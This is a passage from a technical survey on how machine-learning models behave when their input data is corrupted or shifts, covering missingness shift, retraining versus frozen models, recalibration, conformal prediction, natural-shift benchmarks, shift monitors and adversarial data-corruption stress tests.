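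Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied data in which the rate of missing values changes between training and use, and missing values appear as zeros. They prove that the change is a covariate shift if every row also has flags marking which values are missing, and if values go missing at random or in a way that depends only on features that are always recorded. Without flags it is not a covariate shift, because a zero may be a real measurement or a missing value, and the proportions of the two change. Flags help only a model trained on data with missing values, because a model trained on complete data has had no chance to learn how to use them.

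Their motivating case is a hospital record. In October 2021 about 79% of American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine, but a regional healthcare provider had only 40.5% of 121,329 tested adults marked as vaccinated, probably because many had their injections elsewhere. Suppose that 80% were really vaccinated, that 2% of vaccinated and 10% of unvaccinated patients become seriously ill, and that whether a vaccination is recorded is unrelated to risk. Two-thirds of the patients without a mark are then vaccinated, and the risk in that group is 4.7%. If the provider adds a question to its intake form and every vaccination gets recorded, only unvaccinated patients remain without a mark, and their risk is 10%. A frozen model would still predict 4.7%, less than half the true risk, even though the data have improved and no patient's health has changed.

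### Experiments that include a refitted model

The best-known direct comparison comes from research on explaining image classifiers. Researchers often check whether an explanation has found the important pixels by deleting those pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information was lost or because the altered images differ from the training images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and measured the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50.

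| Network and images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on clean images | 76.68% |
| Trained on clean images, tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The frozen network lost 76 points, and retraining recovered 63 of them. Lost information accounts for at most the other 13, since a better network or longer training might have recovered more. Anyone who saw only the frozen result would have concluded that a tenth of the pixels is practically useless for recognising objects.

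Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four carry a weak signal about the label, while a large random disturbance affects all 16. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, a frozen linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but a retrained model lost no accuracy until the informative features started to go. The formula for the data suggests that the frozen model used the uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Setting those features to a constant breaks that subtraction, but a retrained model can learn new weights that predict the label from the remaining four.

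Zhou and colleagues show that the damage from such a broken subtraction has no upper limit. One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, has two features and a target:

$$X_2 = -3X_1 + \nu_2, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \nu_Y,$$

where X₁, ν₂ and ν_Y are independent and standard normal. The target has a variance of 2. With both features, the best linear model predicts 3X₁ + X₂ and has a mean squared error of 1. Suppose that X₁ then goes missing everywhere and the pipeline fills in its mean, 0.

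| Predictor after X₁ goes missing | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, which now predicts X₂ | 10 |
| Always the mean of Y | 2 |
| Refitted model, which predicts 0.1X₂ | 1.9 |

Lost information accounts for the increase from 1 to 1.9, and misfit accounts for the increase from 1.9 to 10. Masking caused no misfit with one feature and equally common classes, but that result can't be assumed to hold when features correct for one another.

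A refitted model is an imperfect standard for judging the frozen one, because it is a different model and may use different features. If two features carry the same information, removing one will not affect a refitted model, even if the frozen model depended on it. Refitting also takes a lot of computation. Van der Lende and colleagues use five corruptions at five non-zero severities, so refitting with five training runs per combination would take 125 trainings for each type of model on each dataset, on top of the original five. Refitting one strong reference model once per combination and comparing every frozen model with it would take 25 trainings.

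Comparing two frozen models on the same corrupted rows can partly show whether errors come from lost information. If one model is right on 80% of the rows and the other on 70%, the information needed for 80% accuracy must still be there, so at least ten percentage points of the weaker model's errors have another cause. On the seizure data, for example, the sigma point process lost accuracy more sharply than the ensemble under the same corruptions, so some of its drop was avoidable. The comparison cannot show whether any of the ensemble's own drop was avoidable.

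### Recalibration on corrupted data

When only the probabilities are wrong, as under noise, rescaling and permutation in the two-class example, they can be corrected by adjusting the model's output without changing the model. The right adjustment is hard to find without labels from the corrupted data. In 2021, two groups tried to prepare for this by corrupting their own labelled validation images.

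In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues added random noise to the validation images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to chance. They fitted the temperature to these noisy images and tested the method on other distortions, such as rotation and shearing. For one network on CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.323 without adjustment, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with the noisy validation set. The method gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling for nine of eleven networks. For one ImageNet network it raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.093, which was worse than no adjustment.

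On clean images, however, the model was about as badly calibrated with the new temperature as with no adjustment. Tomani and colleagues also calculated ECE over all ten severities together, so underconfidence on mild distortions may have offset overconfidence on severe ones within the same bin. *Isotonic regression*, a more flexible adjustment, fits a rising step function from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. When they fitted it to the noisy images, the model stayed well calibrated on clean ones.

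Salvador and colleagues fit a temperature to each of several corrupted copies of the validation set, then apply the one from the copy whose mean confidence is closest to that of the unlabelled test images. In their illustration, the test images had an elastic distortion and the copies were pixelated at six levels. The copy at the fourth level was closest in mean confidence, and its temperature also gave the lowest calibration error.

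The method relies on confidence falling as the corruption gets more severe. This is common with images but does not happen in the two-class example, where mean confidence stays at about 0.91 under both noise and permutation. Matching on mean confidence therefore cannot distinguish noisy or permuted data from clean data, and would probably leave permuted data uncorrected.

### What labels from the corrupted data would buy

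*Conformal prediction* predicts a set of labels, rather than a single one, that should contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 80%. A score measures how badly each label fits an input. The method finds the threshold that about 80% of the true labels in a calibration set score below, and then includes every label that scores below it. The guarantee holds if the calibration and test rows are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, and fails if only the test rows are corrupted.

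Siahkali and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with an altered appearance and added noise of strength σ. They compared a threshold from clean labelled images with one from labelled images that had the same corruption as the test images. The second threshold is an *oracle*, because a user would rarely have labels for corrupted images. Both sets of images have ten classes, and the target is 80%.

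| Images | σ | Coverage, clean threshold | Set size, clean threshold | Coverage, oracle | Set size, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.7 | 72% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 37% | 0.45 | 80% | 3.18 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 24% | 0.41 | 80% | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 80% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 80% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 80% | 5.06 |

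Changing one number restored the coverage at every severity without changing the classifier, but the sets became much less useful. Choosing eight of the ten digits at random would also give 80% coverage, so a set of 5.5 digits contains little information. The test doesn't show whether the digits themselves had become unreadable, because a retrained classifier might have produced far smaller sets.

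A user without labels can sometimes spot a problem from the set sizes under the clean threshold. An average of 0.41 digits means at least 59% of the sets were empty, which is easy to notice. On CIFAR-10, however, the average size fell only from 0.91 to 0.83 while coverage fell from 76% to 30%.

Siahkali and colleagues also tried using the classifier's own predictions in place of true labels. Coverage under the strongest noise was then 33% on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10. Assigning random labels to uncertain images, to raise the threshold, increased coverage to 53% and 78%, but neither version restores the guarantee.

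### Cleaning the data and training on corrupted data

When the fault in the input is known, the obvious remedy is to repair it, but while a known rescaling can be undone exactly, missing values can only be estimated. *Prior-Aligned Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested whether automatic cleaning improves the calibration of TabPFN v2, choosing the cleaning steps largely by TabPFN's accuracy on validation rows. In a single run on five datasets, cleaning lowered ECE by between 0.001 and 0.008 for each of four kinds of injected error. This advantage disappeared over eight random seeds on ten datasets with 15% of the values missing at random, where mean ECE was 0.046 without cleaning and 0.049 with it. The longer test did not include the outliers and duplicated rows used in the single run, so it remains open whether cleaning improves calibration for those errors.

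Cleaning may still help a frozen model despite this result. Berti-Equille put the errors into the whole dataset, so the labelled rows TabPFN used as context had the same gaps as the rows it had to predict. The "uncleaned" model was therefore in effect a refitted one. TabPFN v2 also flags missing values internally, and its low ECE is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues prove about flags. Cleaning can help more when the context rows are complete and only the new rows have gaps, which this study did not test.

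Training on corrupted data from the start is also an option, but it may protect only against the corruption used in training. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, cite experiments in which networks trained on one kind of image noise outperformed people on that kind but not on others. The two-class example has the same limitation. A model refitted to noise at s = 0.8 is perfectly calibrated under that noise. On clean data it is underconfident by 0.14, with a mean confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.909. Under permutation at s = 0.8 it is overconfident by 0.18, which is less than the original model's 0.33 but still large. Refitting helps if the fault is permanent and known, but it may do harm if the fault is later repaired.

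### The case for leaving the model frozen

All these remedies take time, and someone has to notice the fault first. A deployed model keeps making predictions in the meantime. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the provider could change its intake form overnight, but the outcomes needed to retrain the model would take weeks or months to arrive. Testing the model without retraining measures the harm done during that delay. Refitting it before the test would give the wrong answer, because the repair would already have been made.

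For this purpose, the model's confidence needs to fall when its accuracy does, whatever the cause, since lower confidence could prompt someone to repeat a blood test. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis is no better off if the blood sample contained too little information for any model to get it right. The cause matters when the hospital decides what to do next. If a retrained model does much better on the same corrupted records, retraining is worth the effort. If it does no better, the money should go towards fixing the instrument.

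## Whether synthetic corruptions predict real shifts

A corruption test gives direct evidence only about problems that resemble the corruptions it applies. If a hospital's sensors sometimes go blank, and masking that resembles those blanks makes its model overconfident, then the model has a problem with blank sensors. But a model that copes with all five corruptions may still do badly under changes nobody simulated, such as a new patient population or a recession. Showing that it will do well under those changes requires evidence from *natural shifts*, in which the data changed without an experimenter altering it.

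### Evidence from photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared synthetic and natural shifts on 204 ImageNet classifiers. The synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions, while the natural shifts used unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, which reproduces the original ImageNet test set with new images.

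A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test set, whether or not it is robust, as ResNet-50 did on corrupted images despite losing slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β through the results of 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. A model's *effective robustness* is its distance above that curve:

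$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to cause errors, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

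These figures are for averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and proposes a method for finding good selections.

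Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian, and compared performance under 15 synthetic corruptions with that on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
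|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real conditions it predicts.

The average correlation of 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found and the 0.24 from 2020 can both be right, because the 0.759 comes from raw scores, without removing the effect of general accuracy. Suppose a network's score under corruption is its general skill plus a part specific to corruptions, and its score in bad weather is the same skill plus a part specific to weather. If skill has a variance of 3, each specific part has a variance of 1, and all three are independent, the two scores have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Yet for two equally skilled networks,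 corruption scores would not help predict which one does better in bad weather. The raw correlation is useful for picking a network, although accuracy on clean images might have served just as well.

### Real shifts in tables

For numerical tables, researchers have mostly measured natural shifts without testing whether synthetic corruptions predict them. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three real shifts. The models predicted whether people repay home-equity credit, whether children have high levels of lead in their blood, and whether Americans vote. In the voting task, the shifted test rows came from Southern states and the labelled examples came from the rest of the country.

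The area under the ROC curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic) fell by between 0.003 for voting and 0.060 for blood lead. Two of the nine models have no voting result because they needed too much computation. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse under shift, but they also mention that some did slightly better on the shifted rows of certain datasets. The unshifted test set for home-equity credit has only 278 rows, so an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03, and even a fall of 0.05 on that dataset could be chance.

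Loza and colleagues did not measure calibration, and AUC is no substitute for it. The home-equity shift is mainly a change in how common each outcome is, which can leave AUC unchanged. In the two-class example, if class +1 shrinks from half of the rows to a fifth while x keeps the same distribution within each class, AUC stays at 0.970. But at x = 0.2 the frozen model still gives class +1 a probability of 0.71, when the correct probability is now 0.38. The share of its +1 predictions that are right falls from 91% to 71%.

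*Beyond IID* (2026) covers far more data, with 11 models and 142 datasets. It splits each dataset randomly, by time or by group, depending on the application. Splits by time put later rows in the test set, and splits by group ensure that no group, such as a hospital or customer, appears in both training and test rows. Foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. They fell behind on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. They also fell behind on data split by time, but 57% of those datasets were that large, compared with 8% of the others, and the effect of time was not significant once the analysis controlled for size.

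These results rank models against one another and do not measure how much each model's performance fell under the shift. When the researchers replaced the grouped split with a random one on two grouped datasets, the new model rankings had rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with those from the grouped split. A corruption test usually starts from a random split, so the model that scores best on it may not be the best choice for a hospital that supplied no training data.

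### One shift with eight outcomes

The damage from a natural shift can also vary enormously between models under the same shift. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied this on eight prediction tasks from one company-style database of sales orders. Lee trained boosted-tree models on orders placed before February 2020 and used half of the orders from February to July 2020 to set thresholds for prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. Lee then tested the sets on orders placed after July 2020, deeper into the COVID-19 pandemic.

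The table gives the average over 50 training runs. *Concentration* is the most important feature's share of the total importance. Lee calculated importance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features.

| Predicted item | Classes | Concentration | Coverage, February to July | Coverage, after July | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
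| Shipping condition | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |

In the three worst cases, the prediction sets got smaller as coverage collapsed, so the predictions became more confident as they became less accurate. For shipping condition and sales group, the main feature was the sales document number. Only 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test period, so the models relied on a feature whose values were almost all new. But new document numbers appear every year, and coverage fell 6 to 143 times less in a comparison that ended before the pandemic, so the new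 numbers alone don't seem to explain the collapse.

Concentration had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the coverage lost, but the number of classes had a correlation of 0.74, and eight tasks are too few to separate their effects. Lee added eight datasets from other fields and found a correlation of 0.85 for concentration over all 16, with no remaining effect of the number of classes. But four of the added datasets had no real shift, and their models had low concentration and kept their coverage. This strengthens the correlation without testing whether low concentration protects against a shift. The relationship was also weak for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43), and the sales-office model shows that high concentration can be harmless if the important features stay stable.

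If dependence on one feature does matter, randomly corrupting individual values is a poor way to detect it. Masking 10% of all values leaves the most important feature intact in 90% of rows, but almost every pandemic-era order had an unfamiliar document number. Permuting the whole column would not reproduce this either, because it only supplies old numbers. The experimenter would have to replace the column with values from outside the training range.

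Coverage also varied by chance between training runs. For the sales group, the 95% interval for mean coverage over 50 runs was 3% to 22%, which implies a standard deviation of about 33 points between single runs. With the five runs that most corruption studies use, the 95% interval would have extended about 40 points on either side of the mean.

### Novelty and harm

Lee also applied three standard tests that compare the distributions of old and new data. The tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the coverage lost. The two-class example also shows that the size of a change in the data doesn't determine how much it harms a model. Rescaling widened the column's distribution without reducing accuracy. Permutation left the distribution unchanged but reduced accuracy by up to 33 points.

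Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a monitor for TabPFN and a similar foundation model, TabICL, that should sound an alarm only when a shift does harm. They call it CALD, and it works without labels for the new data:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from familiar data as an *anchor*, and record the model's predictions on a batch of new rows.
2. Adjust the model's final layers briefly, with two aims at once: to be right on the anchor and to contradict its own recorded predictions on the new batch.
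3. Measure the log loss on the anchor. If the new rows are like the familiar ones, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can contradict itself there without forgetting the anchor, so the loss is lower.
4. Sound the alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trials with familiar batches.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 shifts. Half of the datasets were ordinary tables, and the others were images or texts that another network had converted into columns of numbers. The table lists the shifts by how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost, and gives the share of batches each detector flagged. The first three detectors use the model's confidence, the distance to the nearest familiar rows, and MMD, a statistical test for a difference between two distributions.

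| Shifted dataset | Type | Accuracy lost | Confidence | Distance | MMD | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Table | −9.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes Readmission | Table | −2.3 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Reviews | Text | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Credit Default | Table | 2.8 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
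| Folktables income | Table | 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Bank Marketing | Table | 4.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | Images | 4.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| CivilComments | Text | 7.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 | Images | 8.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | Images | 11.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 to 10.1 | Images | 12.4 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
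| UCI Heart Disease | Table | 15.6 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PACS | Images | 27.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covertype | Table | 83.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues count the first seven shifts as harmless and the last seven as harmful. On Adult Income, accuracy rose by more than nine points under the shift, but 12 of the 15 other detectors flagged every batch. Distance and MMD caught most harmful shifts mainly because they flagged almost everything.

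CALD raised no alarms on Adult Income but gave false alarms on nearly every batch of Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. It missed more than a quarter of the heart-disease batches, and with TabPFN it missed 81% of the Camelyon17 tissue images. Nguyen and colleagues explain why such a monitor can never be perfect. A change in the mix of inputs lowers accuracy only if it raises the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, and the monitor cannot identify those inputs without labels.

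The model's own confidence did surprisingly well. Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, it set off the alarm on 95% of batches, the same as CALD with TabICL. On the harmless shifts it gave false alarms on 55% of batches, against 43% for CALD with TabICL and 53% with TabPFN. The comparison probably favors CALD, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using data known to be shifted, although they report similar average results with a fixed rate. Confidence evidently changes under many natural shifts, so a corruption like permutation, which does not change it at all, looks like an unusually hard case. But only two of the seven harmful shifts involved ordinary tables.

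The threshold for harm is 4.8 points of accuracy because that is the smallest loss reliably detectable with 1,280 test rows. A bank might well object to a loss of 4.4 points, which this threshold treats as harmless. Harm is also defined only as lost accuracy, so multiplying x by 10 in the two-class example would count as harmless, although it raises log loss from 0.221 to 1.141. Nguyen and colleagues also place engineering errors outside CALD's scope, which would exclude many of the faults that corruption tests imitate.

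### Errors that follow a pattern

Random corruption can also be milder than real faults because real faults tend to follow a pattern. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For 91% of these columns, they could use the other columns to predict which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps found.) This suggests that most gaps are systematic, although F1 overstates how predictable the gaps are in mostly empty columns. If 85% of a column is missing, guessing "missing" every time scores 0.92.

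The Savage system searches for the pattern of errors that hurts a model most. A pattern is a set of conditions on a row, such as "works part time and is under 30", and the chance that a matching row gets an error. The search starts with conditions on one column, keeps the most harmful ones, and adds a condition on another column to each. For each candidate, an optimiser tunes the cut-offs and probabilities. Users can cap the share of corrupted rows and rule out patterns they find implausible.

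Savage corrupts the *training* data, retrains the model and usually tests it on clean rows, rather than testing a frozen model on corrupted ones. Zhu and colleagues report that patterned errors in about 5% of the data can do severe damage, far more than random errors. They compare the two directly only from 10% upward, using missing values in a table of adults' incomes. Their result for random errors is the worst of 100 random attempts.

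| Rows corrupted | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, Savage | Neural network, random | Neural network, Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AUC 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranks people the wrong way round. Randomly missing values hardly matter because the remaining values are still a fair sample, so the model learns nearly the right relationship. When values go missing mainly for people with one outcome, the remaining rows show a false relationship, and the retrained model applies it to everyone.

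Savage also weakened the guarantees of conformal prediction. Zhu and colleagues used it on data from 442 diabetes patients, removing up to about a fifth of the values in one column of the training data. They tested standard conformal prediction and a version designed for missing values.

| Method | Target coverage | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
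| Designed for missing values | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Standard | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Designed for missing values | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% |

The version designed for missing values assumes that gaps do not depend on the outcome once the other features are known, but Savage's patterns break that assumption. The experiment doesn't compare these patterns with random gaps, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the pattern. The search also picks the pattern that scores worst on the test rows. If the reported coverage comes from those same rows, chance exaggerates the drop in coverage, especially with so few patients.

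Errors in test data alone cannot do this much overall damage. When the model is frozen and makes each prediction separately, a corrupted row affects only its own prediction, so errors in 5% of the rows can lower accuracy by at most five points. In the two-class example, permuting 5% of the values at random lowers accuracy from 0.909 to 0.889, and the most harmful choice of rows and values lowers it to 0.859. The pattern of errors still matters for a frozen model because it can concentrate the damage. If the 5% are all the patients of one clinic, the model could be wrong about every one of them while its overall accuracy looks acceptable.

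### Whether worst cases are representative

A corruption pattern found by searching for the worst result may be no more typical of real data than random errors are. In a diabetes dataset from India, Savage's search produced a pattern that removed values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With 10% of the rows corrupted, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81, compared with 0.88 for a pattern that other researchers had written by hand. With 30% corrupted, the scores were 0.36 and 0.87. Zhu and colleagues call their setting realistic because whether a value is missing sometimes depends on the outcome. That is true in general, but they offer no evidence that any clinic loses data in this particular way.

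ImageNet-A is a cautionary example from image research. It consists of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, and it was hard mainly for networks like ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate networks scored close to chance on it, while for better networks each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

Savage's patterns seem less tied to one model. Zhu and colleagues found patterns using a data-cleaning method that needs little compute, then reused them against two methods that need much more. The resulting AUC was within 0.01 of what a direct search gave. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that a network's score under its worst corruption predicted its performance in real weather slightly better than its average score did. But they took the worst of 15 fixed corruptions, which is much milder than what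 an open-ended search would find.

The result of a search is best read as a limit on the damage that errors of a given kind could do. The exact pattern matters only if that much damage would be intolerable. Someone then has to check whether the pattern occurs, and Savage's patterns are simple enough to look for in a clinic's records.

### Choosing corruptions from a record of faults

Those records are also the best source for the corruptions. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, based theirs on known laboratory causes. Their tables list the share of each bacterial species in people's gut samples, which the models use to predict diseases such as cirrhosis. Most entries are zero, either because the species is absent or because the measurement missed it. The researchers left the labelled examples alone and changed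 the new samples in three ways. They removed common species, as a different laboratory protocol might, added zeros to imitate a less sensitive measurement, and replaced zeros with positive values to imitate a more sensitive one. They never changed the species most useful for the prediction.

None of the six models withstood all three changes. TabDPT, a foundation model, lost up to 32 points of AUC when zeros were filled in but gained up to 20 points when zeros were added. A test that only added zeros would have made it look exceptionally robust. Perciballi and colleagues filled each zero with a random value from the same species' other samples, to simulate a species that the measurement had missed. This is a realistic error, but they consider a value just above the detection limit more plausible, so the simulated changes were probably too large.

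A fault record can supply the missing details if each entry gives the cause, the dates, the affected rows and columns, and the correct values if anyone recovered them. The cause determines which type of corruption to simulate, and the size of past errors determines how severe to make it. The affected rows show whether the fault follows a pattern. Where both the faulty and the corrected values survive, the experimenter can run the frozen model on each instead of simulating the fault.

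The frequency of each fault matters as well. Suppose the feature in the two-class example is a patient's weight and the log for one year contains three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Share of the year's rows | Accuracy on these rows | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Contribution to the year's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank value, filled with the mean | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Another patient's value | 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.004 |
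| All weights in pounds for three days | 0.8% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

Averaged over the whole year, the model is overconfident by less than one percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. But during the three days when the values were in pounds, it is almost completely certain and right only half the time. A test report should therefore give the gap between confidence and accuracy during each fault, as well as how much that fault adds to the yearly average.

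A log contains only the faults that someone noticed. A range check would catch the weights in pounds on the first day, but a swapped record looks normal and may never be noticed. The test should therefore include permutation even if the log has no swaps. An audit can give an upper bound on the swap rate. If staff compare 300 randomly chosen records with the original documents and find no swaps, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.
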